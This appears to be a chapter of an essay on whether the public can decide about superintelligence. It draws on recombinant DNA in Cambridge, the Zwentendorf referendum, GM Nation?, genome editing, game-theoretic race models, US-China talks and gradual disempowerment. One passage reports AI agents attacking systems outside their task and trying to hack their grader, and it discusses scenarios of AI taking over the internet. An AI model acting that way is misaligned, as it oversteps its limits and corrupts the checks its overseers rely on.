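A lab that consults the public still makes the decision itself, but governments have occasionally let ordinary people decide about a new technology, or at least promised to. Lazar and Pascal, who want the public to choose whether anyone builds AGI, cite human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology if they want to. Human cloning is a rather easy case, because there was never much of a market for it. Genetic engineering and nuclear power are harder tests, because talented scientists and large companies wanted to go ahead with both.

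### Asilomar and Cambridge

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary pause in the riskiest experiments. The following February, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to agree on how to resume the experiments.

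*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the Asilomar meeting from tapes and interviews. The organisers had invited people for their scientific expertise. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter arguing that the public had to take part in the decision, but the meeting never formally discussed it. A panel of lawyers warned that the government would insist on having a say, which made the scientists more eager to settle the matter themselves. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume the research with safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the final statement. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

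The scientists deserve credit for voluntarily pausing the work. But Paul Berg, who chaired the meeting, later wrote that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that such self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence for a while but eventually breeds distrust.

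In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory at P3, the second-highest of the NIH's four levels of physical containment. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing on 23 June 1976. In the transcript published as MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, himself included, wouldn't understand the delegation's abbreviations. Two weeks later the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months while a board of residents studied the matter.

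The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the nine members himself. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained that it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable scientists who hadn't already made up their minds. He also rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents, because they would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. He chose, among others, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. Not all the members were neutral. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes one of them, the Tufts University academic Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People.

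Sullivan asked the board whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. This was a much narrower question than whether anyone ought to engineer genes, and the board explicitly left the philosophical issues aside. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours. All the members agreed that the research could go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required. Laboratories would have to check, for instance, whether the engineered bacteria survived in their workers' intestines. The biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who disagreed about the research, both told the Crimson that the board had impressed them.

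On 7 February 1977, the council voted 9–0 to pass the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). It banned experiments that needed more than P3 containment, fined violators $200 a day, and let the health commissioner close their laboratories. It also covered privately funded work, which the NIH's rules did not. Dalton reported at the time, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, that Vellucci voted for the ordinance only after his proposal for a complete ban had failed.

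Councillor Barbara Ackermann had warned that if scientists couldn't do the research in their labs, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", the next town. She was roughly right that the work would move elsewhere. Scheffler recounts that Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared that the city's rules would delay him, did some of his cloning experiments at Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare laboratory. Nobody asked the people of Wiltshire, where the laboratory is, whether they would allow the experiments.

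In 1978 the Cambridge council accidentally repealed its ordinance on recombinant DNA. Nobody noticed until 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory. Biogen then helped the city restore the rules. Its managers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and they preferred a city that had already debated the research to neighbouring ones where the debate might be about to start. According to Cambridge Day, 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city, and nobody has linked a public health crisis to the research. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still bans work at the highest level of containment.

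Of these cases, Cambridge is the best evidence that lay people can decide responsibly about a technology they had never heard of a year earlier. The panel there took its time, questioned both sides and gave reasons. But it also reached the conclusion most of the experts wanted, which makes it easier for people to call the panel responsible.

### A finished reactor in Austria

Austrians went against the experts. By 1978 the country's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, 35 kilometres west of Vienna, was ready to start. The Social Democratic government supported it. The conservative People's Party had also supported it until 1977, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. After large demonstrations, the government announced a referendum that it assumed it would win, according to *40 Jahre Zwentendorf* by the conservation group Naturschutzbund.

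The ballot asked whether parliament's decision of 7 July on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, including the start-up of Zwentendorf, should become law. Voters had the rival campaigns to inform them, not a single balanced briefing like the one members of a citizens' assembly receive. The Naturschutzbund says supporters of nuclear power spent millions on the campaign. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had also hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who had nothing against reactors a reason to vote no.

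On 5 November 1978, the vote on the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant was 1,606,308 against (50.47%) and 1,576,839 for (49.53%), a margin of fewer than 30,000, according to Zwentendorf nuclear power plant's *The year 1978*. Turnout was 64%, so just under a third of the electorate voted against the power station, which was already finished. Nuclear Monitor's *The AAI-Page* (1998) calls the vote the world's first binding national referendum on nuclear energy. On 15 December parliament banned electricity production from nuclear fission, and the plant never ran.

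Even someone who wants a two-thirds majority for launching a superintelligence could accept this narrow margin, because the voters had refused something and could change their minds later while the reactor was still there. Their leaders hoped they would. According to the House of Austrian History, Kreisky and the government that followed his looked into opening the plant, until the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 ended such plans. The refusal survived several years of official reluctance, probably in part because parliament had made it law and nobody can run a nuclear power station unnoticed.

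Austria held its referendum on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant after building it, which made a no vote expensive. The plant cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, including upkeep and the eventual sale of its parts (Zwentendorf nuclear power plant, *After the referendum*). Had the government asked before building it, a no vote would have cost very little. The vote also protected Austrians only from their own reactor, and fallout from Chernobyl still reached them.

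### Advice that governments could ignore

Britain and France also consulted the public but left the decision to politicians. *GM Nation?* was a government-sponsored debate, held in 2002 and 2003, on whether British farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Its official purpose was to give the government meaningful information about people's views "to inform decision making" (quoted in Gaskell, 2004, *Science policy and society*). Anyone could go to a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, so people with strong opinions were more likely to take part.

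The organisers' report, published in September 2003, found general unease and little support for growing GM crops soon. It also found that attitudes hardened as people engaged more with the subject. Times Higher Education reported this under the headline *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003), which implies that understanding caused the scepticism, but people who were already worried may simply have engaged more. Participants wanted further trials, firm regulation and evidence of benefits to society as well as to producers. According to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), many also suspected that the government had already decided and that the debate was "only a camouflage".

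Independent researchers who spent a year studying the debate concluded that it had overstated how strongly people opposed GM food (FoodNavigator, *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004). But the mistrust wasn't confined to activists. In a representative survey of 1,363 people that began just after the debate ended, 79% agreed that organisations separate from government should regulate GM food (Ipsos, *GM Food*).

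In March 2004 the government agreed in principle to let farmers grow one type of GM maize, with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. It's hard to tell how much the debate contributed to this outcome. The government could have approved the maize without conditions whatever the public had told it, and sceptical participants would then have felt they were right to expect that the debate would not affect the decision.

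President Emmanuel Macron promised much more to France's Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its organisers drew 150 people by lot and asked them how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% between 1990 and 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". The members held hearings and debates for more than eight months and delivered 149 proposals on 21 June 2020, according to CESE, the state advisory council that organised the convention. Most proposals had the support of over 90% of members (The Irish Times' *Macron to receive citizens' convention members following climate report*).

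Macron had promised that the proposals would go "without filters" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations, except for three that he reserved the right to reject. The consultancy Carbone 4 later counted 18 proposals that the government adopted unchanged, 26 that it dropped and 105 that it adopted in part, a label that could cover anything from slight to nearly full adoption. In May 2021 Forteza, a member of parliament, asked the environment minister about the promise on a citizen's behalf (*Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*, 2021). The question lapsed when the parliamentary term ended over a year later.

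The members still had some influence. *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) finds that several of their ideas were new to established political debate, and that more detailed recommendations got a better response. But the convention had no means of making the president keep his word. It also could not claim that the public agreed with everything it proposed. Its proposal to cut the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour had the support of only 60% of its members and was unpopular with the public. In a poll described in Vernaillen's *French Citizens want a referendum on climate measures*, 81% of French adults wanted a referendum on the most important proposals, but none was held.

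### Genome editing and "broad societal consensus"

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so the resulting children can pass the changes on to their descendants. In December 2015, American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit on it in Washington. *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), the organisers' statement, said it would be irresponsible to use the technique in patients until researchers had dealt with the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence sets two similar conditions.

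The organisers didn't specify whose consensus they meant or how to recognise it. Their statement also had no legal force, as Motherboard's *How to Ethically Modify the DNA of Humans* noted. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited embryos to make them resistant to HIV and that twin girls had already been born. He had told few people beforehand. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, but the girls will have the edited genes for life.

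He Jiankui announced his work just as a second summit was opening in Hong Kong. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) condemned the work and recalled the conditions set in 2015. It also said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. Nobody had shown that society had moved any closer to a consensus since 2015.

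One of the more serious attempts to find out what people think about embryo editing took place in Britain in September 2022, when 21 people with personal experience of genetic disease spent a week as a citizens' jury (Wellcome Connecting Science's *UK Citizens' Jury on Genome Editing*). They concluded that the government should consider debating a change in the law to allow it for serious conditions, though a minority thought it was too early for that debate, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023). The jurors knew better than most people what such a disease does to a family, but they were a small group with an unusual stake in the answer, and their conclusion can't stand in for a whole society's consent.

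The restraint has mostly held in written rules. In 2024 no country explicitly permitted heritable editing in patients, and China had tightened its guidelines, according to BioNews' *South Africa may allow heritable human genome editing*. But a rule can weaken without public debate. Baylis and Hasson pointed out that South Africa had added wording to its research guidelines that seemed to allow the creation of genetically modified children, and that hardly anyone had noticed. The section was gone by the following year (Mahomed, Ramsay and Pepper, 2025, *Section on heritable human genome editing withdrawn*). South Africans did not hold a national dialogue on whether to allow the practice until after the section was withdrawn.

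### How far the comparisons go

None of these technologies is much like superintelligence, and each differs from it in its own way. The table leaves out the French convention, which covered a range of policies.

| Technology | Who could suffer if it went wrong | Could outsiders see the work? | Could people undo it? | Commercial pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge | Mainly the city, but an escaped organism might spread | Partly, since the labs were known but the experiments were small | They could stop the research but might not recall an organism | Weak in 1976, strong a few years later |
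| Nuclear power, Zwentendorf | Austria and its neighbours | Yes | They could shut the plant, but not remove fallout | Strong, with the plant already built |
| GM crops, Britain | Other farms and the countryside | Mostly, since crops grow outdoors | Partly, since genes can spread to other plants | Strong |
| Heritable genome editing | The children and their descendants | Hardly | Not for the children | Weak |
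| Superintelligence | Everyone | Partly, since data centres are visible but models inside them are not | Perhaps not | Very strong |

The comparison with Cambridge is weakest on commercial pressure. When the citizens' board met, no company had a laboratory in the city to protect. By 1982 Cambridge needed jobs and tax revenue, and even Vellucci had changed his mind. According to Scheffler, the head of the Genetics Institute, another early biotechnology company, recalled meeting Vellucci privately before a public hearing on its new site. Vellucci told him, "I'm going to roast you", but not to worry, because he wanted the company there. A government that asks about superintelligence in 2026 is already in something like Vellucci's later position, because investors, pension funds and its own tax receipts depend on the answer.

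Like superintelligence, genome editing is irreversible and hard for outsiders to see, but it needs far less equipment. He Jiankui could work with a small team and ordinary laboratory supplies, while training the most capable AI models takes enormous data centres. So an inspector would be more likely to find a forbidden training run than a forbidden embryo edit, at least while training remains so expensive. Finding out what a lab does with a model it has already trained would be much harder.

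The record supports the conclusion that ordinary people can handle public decisions about technology. The Cambridge board didn't panic, and participants in *GM Nation?* mostly asked for more evidence and firmer rules. Zwentendorf is the weakest case for this view, because some of the no votes were about Kreisky. Lay people are not known to have made an obviously reckless choice in any of the five cases, though five are too few to show that they never would.

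The other conclusion is that these decisions held only where an authority could enforce them, and only as far as its power reached. Cambridge could close a laboratory within its borders but couldn't stop Gilbert from flying to England. Austria could keep its own reactor switched off. The French convention depended on the goodwill of a president, and the 2015 genome editing summit on the goodwill of every scientist with the right equipment. Enforcement matters just as much when experts decide. The scientists at Asilomar were no wiser or more distinguished as a group than those at the summit, but the NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke their rules.

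Withholding grants wouldn't work on AI labs, which get their money from investors and customers. Cambridge had the same problem with private laboratories, and solved it by treating their research as a public health matter, which the city already had the power to regulate. In the 1980s the consulting firm Arthur D. Little challenged a similar Cambridge rule, which stopped it from handling toxic chemicals that the Department of Defense had hired it to study. Scheffler reports that the highest court in Massachusetts sided with the city.

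## Whether rivalry and speed leave time for a public decision

No court can make a Chinese lab obey an American referendum the way a Massachusetts court could make a company obey Cambridge. If Americans voted to wait and their labs stopped, a lab in another country could carry on and build superintelligence a year later, and Americans would have to live with it like everybody else. Their vote would have affected who built superintelligence but not whether anyone did. It might even have made matters worse, because democracies are the countries most likely to ask their people, and by waiting they could leave the decision to a government that doesn't consult its own.

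House Speaker Mike Johnson used a version of this argument in September 2026. He said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China" (MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)). Labs can make a similar argument about one another, since a lab that waits for a public decision may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't.

The argument fails for labs in the same country, because a law would bind all of them at once. Their rivalry is a reason to pass one. The argument therefore depends on foreign rivals, and even then a vote could still reduce the danger. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one of five labs would launch a dangerous system was 41%. It would fall to 34% if voters stopped the only lab in their country, and to 10% if their country had four of the five labs and they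 stopped all four.

That calculation covers only accidents, though. It would not reassure someone who fears Chinese dominance more than a runaway machine.

### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and its first digital minister, argue that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma. People often use that game, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, to describe arms races. Landemore and Tang describe two AI races, one between labs and one between countries, and say that American labs and officials use the second as their main argument against binding regulation of the first.

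Their alternative is the stag hunt, from a parable of Rousseau's. A group of hunters can catch a stag, enough food for days, if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he fears that the others will. In the AI version, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead that a lab or country gets by racing on alone.

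The table gives invented payoffs for one player in each game. Higher numbers are better.

| You | Your rival | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 4 | 4 |
| Hold back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Holds back | 3 | 5 |
| Race | Races | 3 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that your rival holds back. In the stag hunt, holding back pays 4q on average and racing pays a sure 3, so you should hold back whenever

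4q > 3, or q > 75%

In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back still pays 4q, but racing pays

5q + 1(1 − q) = 4q + 1

Each player does one point better by racing than by holding back, no matter how much it trusts its rival, although both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

The important difference is what you gain by racing while your rival holds back, and that depends on how dangerous you think the machine is. Suppose that racing alone pays 6 if you keep control of the machine and −14 if you lose control of it. If x is the chance of losing control, racing alone pays

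6(1 − x) − 14x = 6 − 20x

A leader who puts the risk at 15% expects a payoff of 3, as in the stag hunt, while one who puts it at 5% expects a payoff of 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Two governments considering the same machine could therefore be playing different games because they disagree about the risk.

President Trump's stated views are a difficulty for Landemore and Tang. He told reporters on 13 September that people were raising "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also said that winning would help address the risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, an Associated Press report (Superville and Tang, 2026). A president with these beliefs faces a prisoner's dilemma, and no assurance about China would persuade him to hold back unless he first changed his mind about the danger.

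The 75% threshold can change too. If falling behind meant living under a rival's rule, the payoff from holding back alone might be −10 instead of 0, and the threshold would rise to about 93%. But racing may not be a safe choice like hunting hare, since Landemore and Tang write that a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". If a joint race pays only 1, because hurried labs make more mistakes, the threshold falls to 50%.

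Trust also gets harder as the number of players grows. If five labs must all hold back, and each thinks every other lab is 90% likely to do so, the chance that the other four all hold back is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To reach the required 75%, each lab would have to be about 93% sure of every other one. A law that bound all the labs in each country would help, because the governments would then have to trust only one another.

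### What inspection could change

Suppose you are in the stag hunt and think your rival is 60% likely to hold back, which isn't enough. Inspectors visit the rival's data centres. They would catch a cheat half the time and never accuse an honest player. If they find nothing, your confidence rises to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%

which is exactly the threshold. Inspectors who caught four cheats in five would raise it to 88%. So inspection doesn't have to be perfect, provided there is some trust to begin with.

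Inspection also reduces the harm from misplaced trust. If you learned within weeks that your rival had resumed, you could resume too and lose only part of your lead. If this raised the payoff from holding back alone from 0 to 2, you would need to be only 50% confident that your rival would hold back too.

In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that your rival is holding back does not remove the reason to race, because racing scores highest when the rival holds back. Cheats would also have to face a penalty. Racing scores one point more than holding back in the table, so if inspectors catch four cheats in five, those caught must lose more than 1.25 points. A government can impose such a penalty on a company fairly easily, but imposing it on another nuclear power is much harder, though the threat to resume racing is a penalty of sorts.

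The only inspectors offered so far are the independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. Landemore and Tang object that the labs engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so their reports can't reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government. Dario Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

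Landemore and Tang want a witness that every side finds credible, and propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of labs and governments. Such an assembly might be more credible than an inspector paid by a lab. But its members couldn't tell for themselves whether a lab was secretly training a stronger model. They would depend on technical inspectors, and governments would still have to let those inspectors in.

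### The labs ask for a slower pace

The idea of pacing AI together came partly from the labs' own staff. In July 2026 employees of the leading companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures by 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later at least 1,171, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet, so their request was more modest than the call for an international slowdown that Landemore and Tang describe.

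On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown for two reasons. First, AI systems had become much better at building their successors, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

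His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have;
- labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second is legally awkward because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver. Within hours, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise about evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is another competitor, wrote "Dario is right". Google's leaders also supported a coordinated slowdown, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar,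 2026).

The labs' leaders all say they would prefer to slow down together, but this does not show whether the labs are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because joint restraint is better than a joint race in both games. The labs are in a stag hunt only if each would hold back once it was sure that its rivals had, and nobody has tested whether they would.

The indirect evidence is mixed. OpenAI's pause in September weakened its competitive position and didn't wait for rivals to join. That is more restraint than a prisoner's dilemma would predict, but the pause followed an accident. Altman said he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, but Basu reports that the company was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Karpf points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. The leaders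 may sincerely see a stag hunt while their investors see a prize for whoever gets there first. A legislature doesn't need to know which is true, because a law with penalties would work in either case.

The Trump administration showed no interest in such a law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that their motives weren't purely altruistic, because they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks was right that a lab can slow down by itself, but labs may well need permission to agree on a pace with their competitors, which was part of what Amodei had asked for.

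In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the most advanced work more generally. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He also thinks AI can be built safely, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts this more than he argues for it.

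So Amodei accepts the race objection to a pause but not to a slowdown. This is consistent if the United States has a lead and spends it carefully. Suppose it is eight months ahead. If American labs stop completely, a rival that keeps its present pace catches up in eight months. If they continue at half speed, catching up takes

8 / (1 − 0.5) = 16 months

Slowing down would therefore leave more time for a public decision than stopping would, at least before anyone overtook the American labs. But the labs would make four months' worth of progress during an eight-month deliberation, and the public might have wanted them to stop where they were.

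### Washington and Beijing

China is less hostile to coordination than people who raise the race objection usually assume. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments took some first steps by setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other.

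The US and Chinese governments published almost identical accounts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's version and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) call it AI. The difference is harmless in a press release, but in a treaty limiting superintelligence it could leave the parties disagreeing about what they had limited.

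Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). But they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and they discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in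 charge of military AI* (2026)).

None of the published terms limits how capable a model may be or lets either country inspect the other's labs. In terms of the games, the two players have started talking but can't yet check on each other. The incident channel might still help in a crisis and give officials on both sides practice at exchanging awkward information, which any inspection scheme would need.

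Xi's calls for cooperation are weak evidence about what China would do, because a country that is behind gains if the leader slows down. But they make it harder to claim that China would never agree, and an American government could test them by making an offer.

A joint slowdown would have to be worth more to China than racing. Just before the November meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Amodei wants to keep export controls while pursuing coordination. The controls protect America's lead and so give Americans more time to decide, but they may also make a joint slowdown look to Beijing like a way of keeping China permanently behind. If joint restraint were worth only 2.5 to China and racing were worth a certain 3, China would race however much it trusted the United States, so the same agreement can be a stag hunt for the leading country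 but not for the one behind. To make restraint more attractive to China, American negotiators might have to offer some relief from the controls or a share in the benefits of the strongest systems.

### How long a decision takes

Even without a foreign rival, the technology might arrive before the public has decided anything. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

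Forecasters disagree about how much time is left. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, he gave about a 20% chance that runaway self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

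These forecasts predict slightly different things. A machine that replaces AI researchers isn't necessarily a superintelligence, though it could shorten the time to one. Public decisions also vary greatly in speed.

| Decision | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue, 2008 | Two weeks from the Treasury's proposal | Law |
| Cambridge, first moratorium, 1976 | Two weeks from the public hearing | Temporary ban |
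| Zwentendorf, 1978 | Four months from parliament's decision to the referendum | Refusal, made law five weeks later |
| Cambridge, full inquiry, 1976–77 | About seven months from the hearing | Local law |
| French climate convention, 2019–20 | Over eight months | Advice |
| Irish assembly and referendum on abortion, 2016–18 | About 18 months from the assembly's first meeting | Constitutional change |
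| EU AI Act, 2021–24 | 40 months from proposal to entry into force | Law, with most duties starting later |

If an assembly began in January 2027 and took as long as the French one, it would finish in September. That could be just in time or slightly too late on the AI Futures Project's forecast. September is also the end of the period in which Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet. A process as slow as the Irish one would last until mid-2028, and one as slow as the EU's would run into 2030. All of them would finish with years to spare on Erdil's median. But he gives a one in five chance of the faster outcome within about two years, which is high enough to justify starting soon.

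Deciding too late is also a worse mistake than deciding too early. If a country holds an assembly in 2027 and Erdil's median is right, it has spent some money and may need to consult the public again when people know more. If it waits until 2029 and the AI Futures Project was right, there may be nothing left to decide. Since that group changed its forecast so much at once, planning around any single date would be unwise.

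The forecast also depends on nobody slowing development down, so the time available is partly a matter of choice. Cambridge kept the riskier experiments on hold while its board of residents studied them, and a legislature could do something similar with AI. For a fixed period, it could forbid labs from letting AI systems build their successors without human control, and it could hold an assembly or a referendum before the ban expired. Amodei's proposed speed limit targets much the same activity, and he argues that slowing down would give society more time for public deliberation.

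Elected representatives routinely make temporary rules, and this delay would lapse on a fixed date, so they could impose it before asking everyone whether they want it, even if that might seem circular. The delay would harm people who are ill, and it would also reduce any lead over China unless China slowed down too.

The greater obstacle at present is that the people who could order such a delay don't want to. Garekar describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and thinks significant legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident. A disaster might well produce a law within two weeks, as the banking crisis did in 2008, but legislators would write it in a panic, with little time to consult anyone.

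## Transfers of authority that nobody votes on

Machines could also gain control without a disaster that would get legislators' attention, through thousands of small choices that people make for good reasons. A hospital buys software that reads scans faster, or a manager lets an AI agent approve routine purchases. Neither thinks of this as deciding whether humans stay in charge, so nobody asks the public about it.

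### How small choices could add up

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the best-known account of how this might happen. They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another reason, which they think may be more important, is that these institutions can't run without people. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, a share that has hardly changed in a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. So most businesses have to sell things that people want and pay people to make them. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

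If machines do the work, that dependence weakens. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies give AI systems more tasks because they are cheaper, and then more decisions because human approval is slow.
2. Less of the economy's income goes to wages, so strikes lose their force and people's spending has less influence on what companies make.
3. Governments raise more tax from AI profits and less from workers, which gives them less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Some oil-rich states already have this problem.
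4. People try to use one institution to repair another, which can just move the problem. If a government replaces lost wages with benefits, for example, citizens come to depend on the government.
5. Eventually people can't direct any of these institutions, even if they are still rich and still hold elections.

No AI system has to scheme or disobey at any stage. Managers don't have to change their minds either. Suppose companies that keep close human oversight make up 90% of an economy and grow by 3% a year, while companies that leave most decisions to AI grow by 10%. After t years, the first group's share of the economy is

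(0.9 × 1.03ᵗ) / (0.9 × 1.03ᵗ + 0.1 × 1.10ᵗ)

which falls to about 25% after 50 years, though no company has changed its policy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this as a risk with no single agent and no single defining event. A regulator that waits for an accident may therefore never have a reason to act.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out resistance. Their feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening, argue about it and fight back. Technology may make a change possible, but people decide whether to adopt it. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very capable AI could cause serious conflict before the AI exists. There are early signs of this. According to Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Maryland's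 governor, Wes Moore, said in November that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents".

This is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable. But resistance may get harder with time, because much of it has relied on people withholding their labour, which accomplishes little at a company with no workers.

Another objection is that the machines' owners could tell them to stop, as long as the machines obey. A law requiring human oversight at every company would also remove the advantage in the example above, at least within one country. Both are possible, but owners who profit from the faster growth have little reason to give that order or ask for such a law, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

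The theory is hard to test because the early stages it describes would look much like ordinary economic growth. Particular fields are easier to examine. A machine can be more accurate than people and still leave the wrong people to suffer from its mistakes. Even an excellent record doesn't show that anyone could judge the machine's work or take the job back if its performance got worse.

### Driverless cars

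California's legislature authorised driverless cars in 2012, when it told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for them. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 it voted 3–1 to let two companies, Waymo and Cruise, charge for rides around the clock in San Francisco. Residents spoke for hours at the meeting and city officials objected, but neither group had a vote. Elected representatives had approved the transfer eleven years earlier, when hardly anyone knew what the cars would be like.

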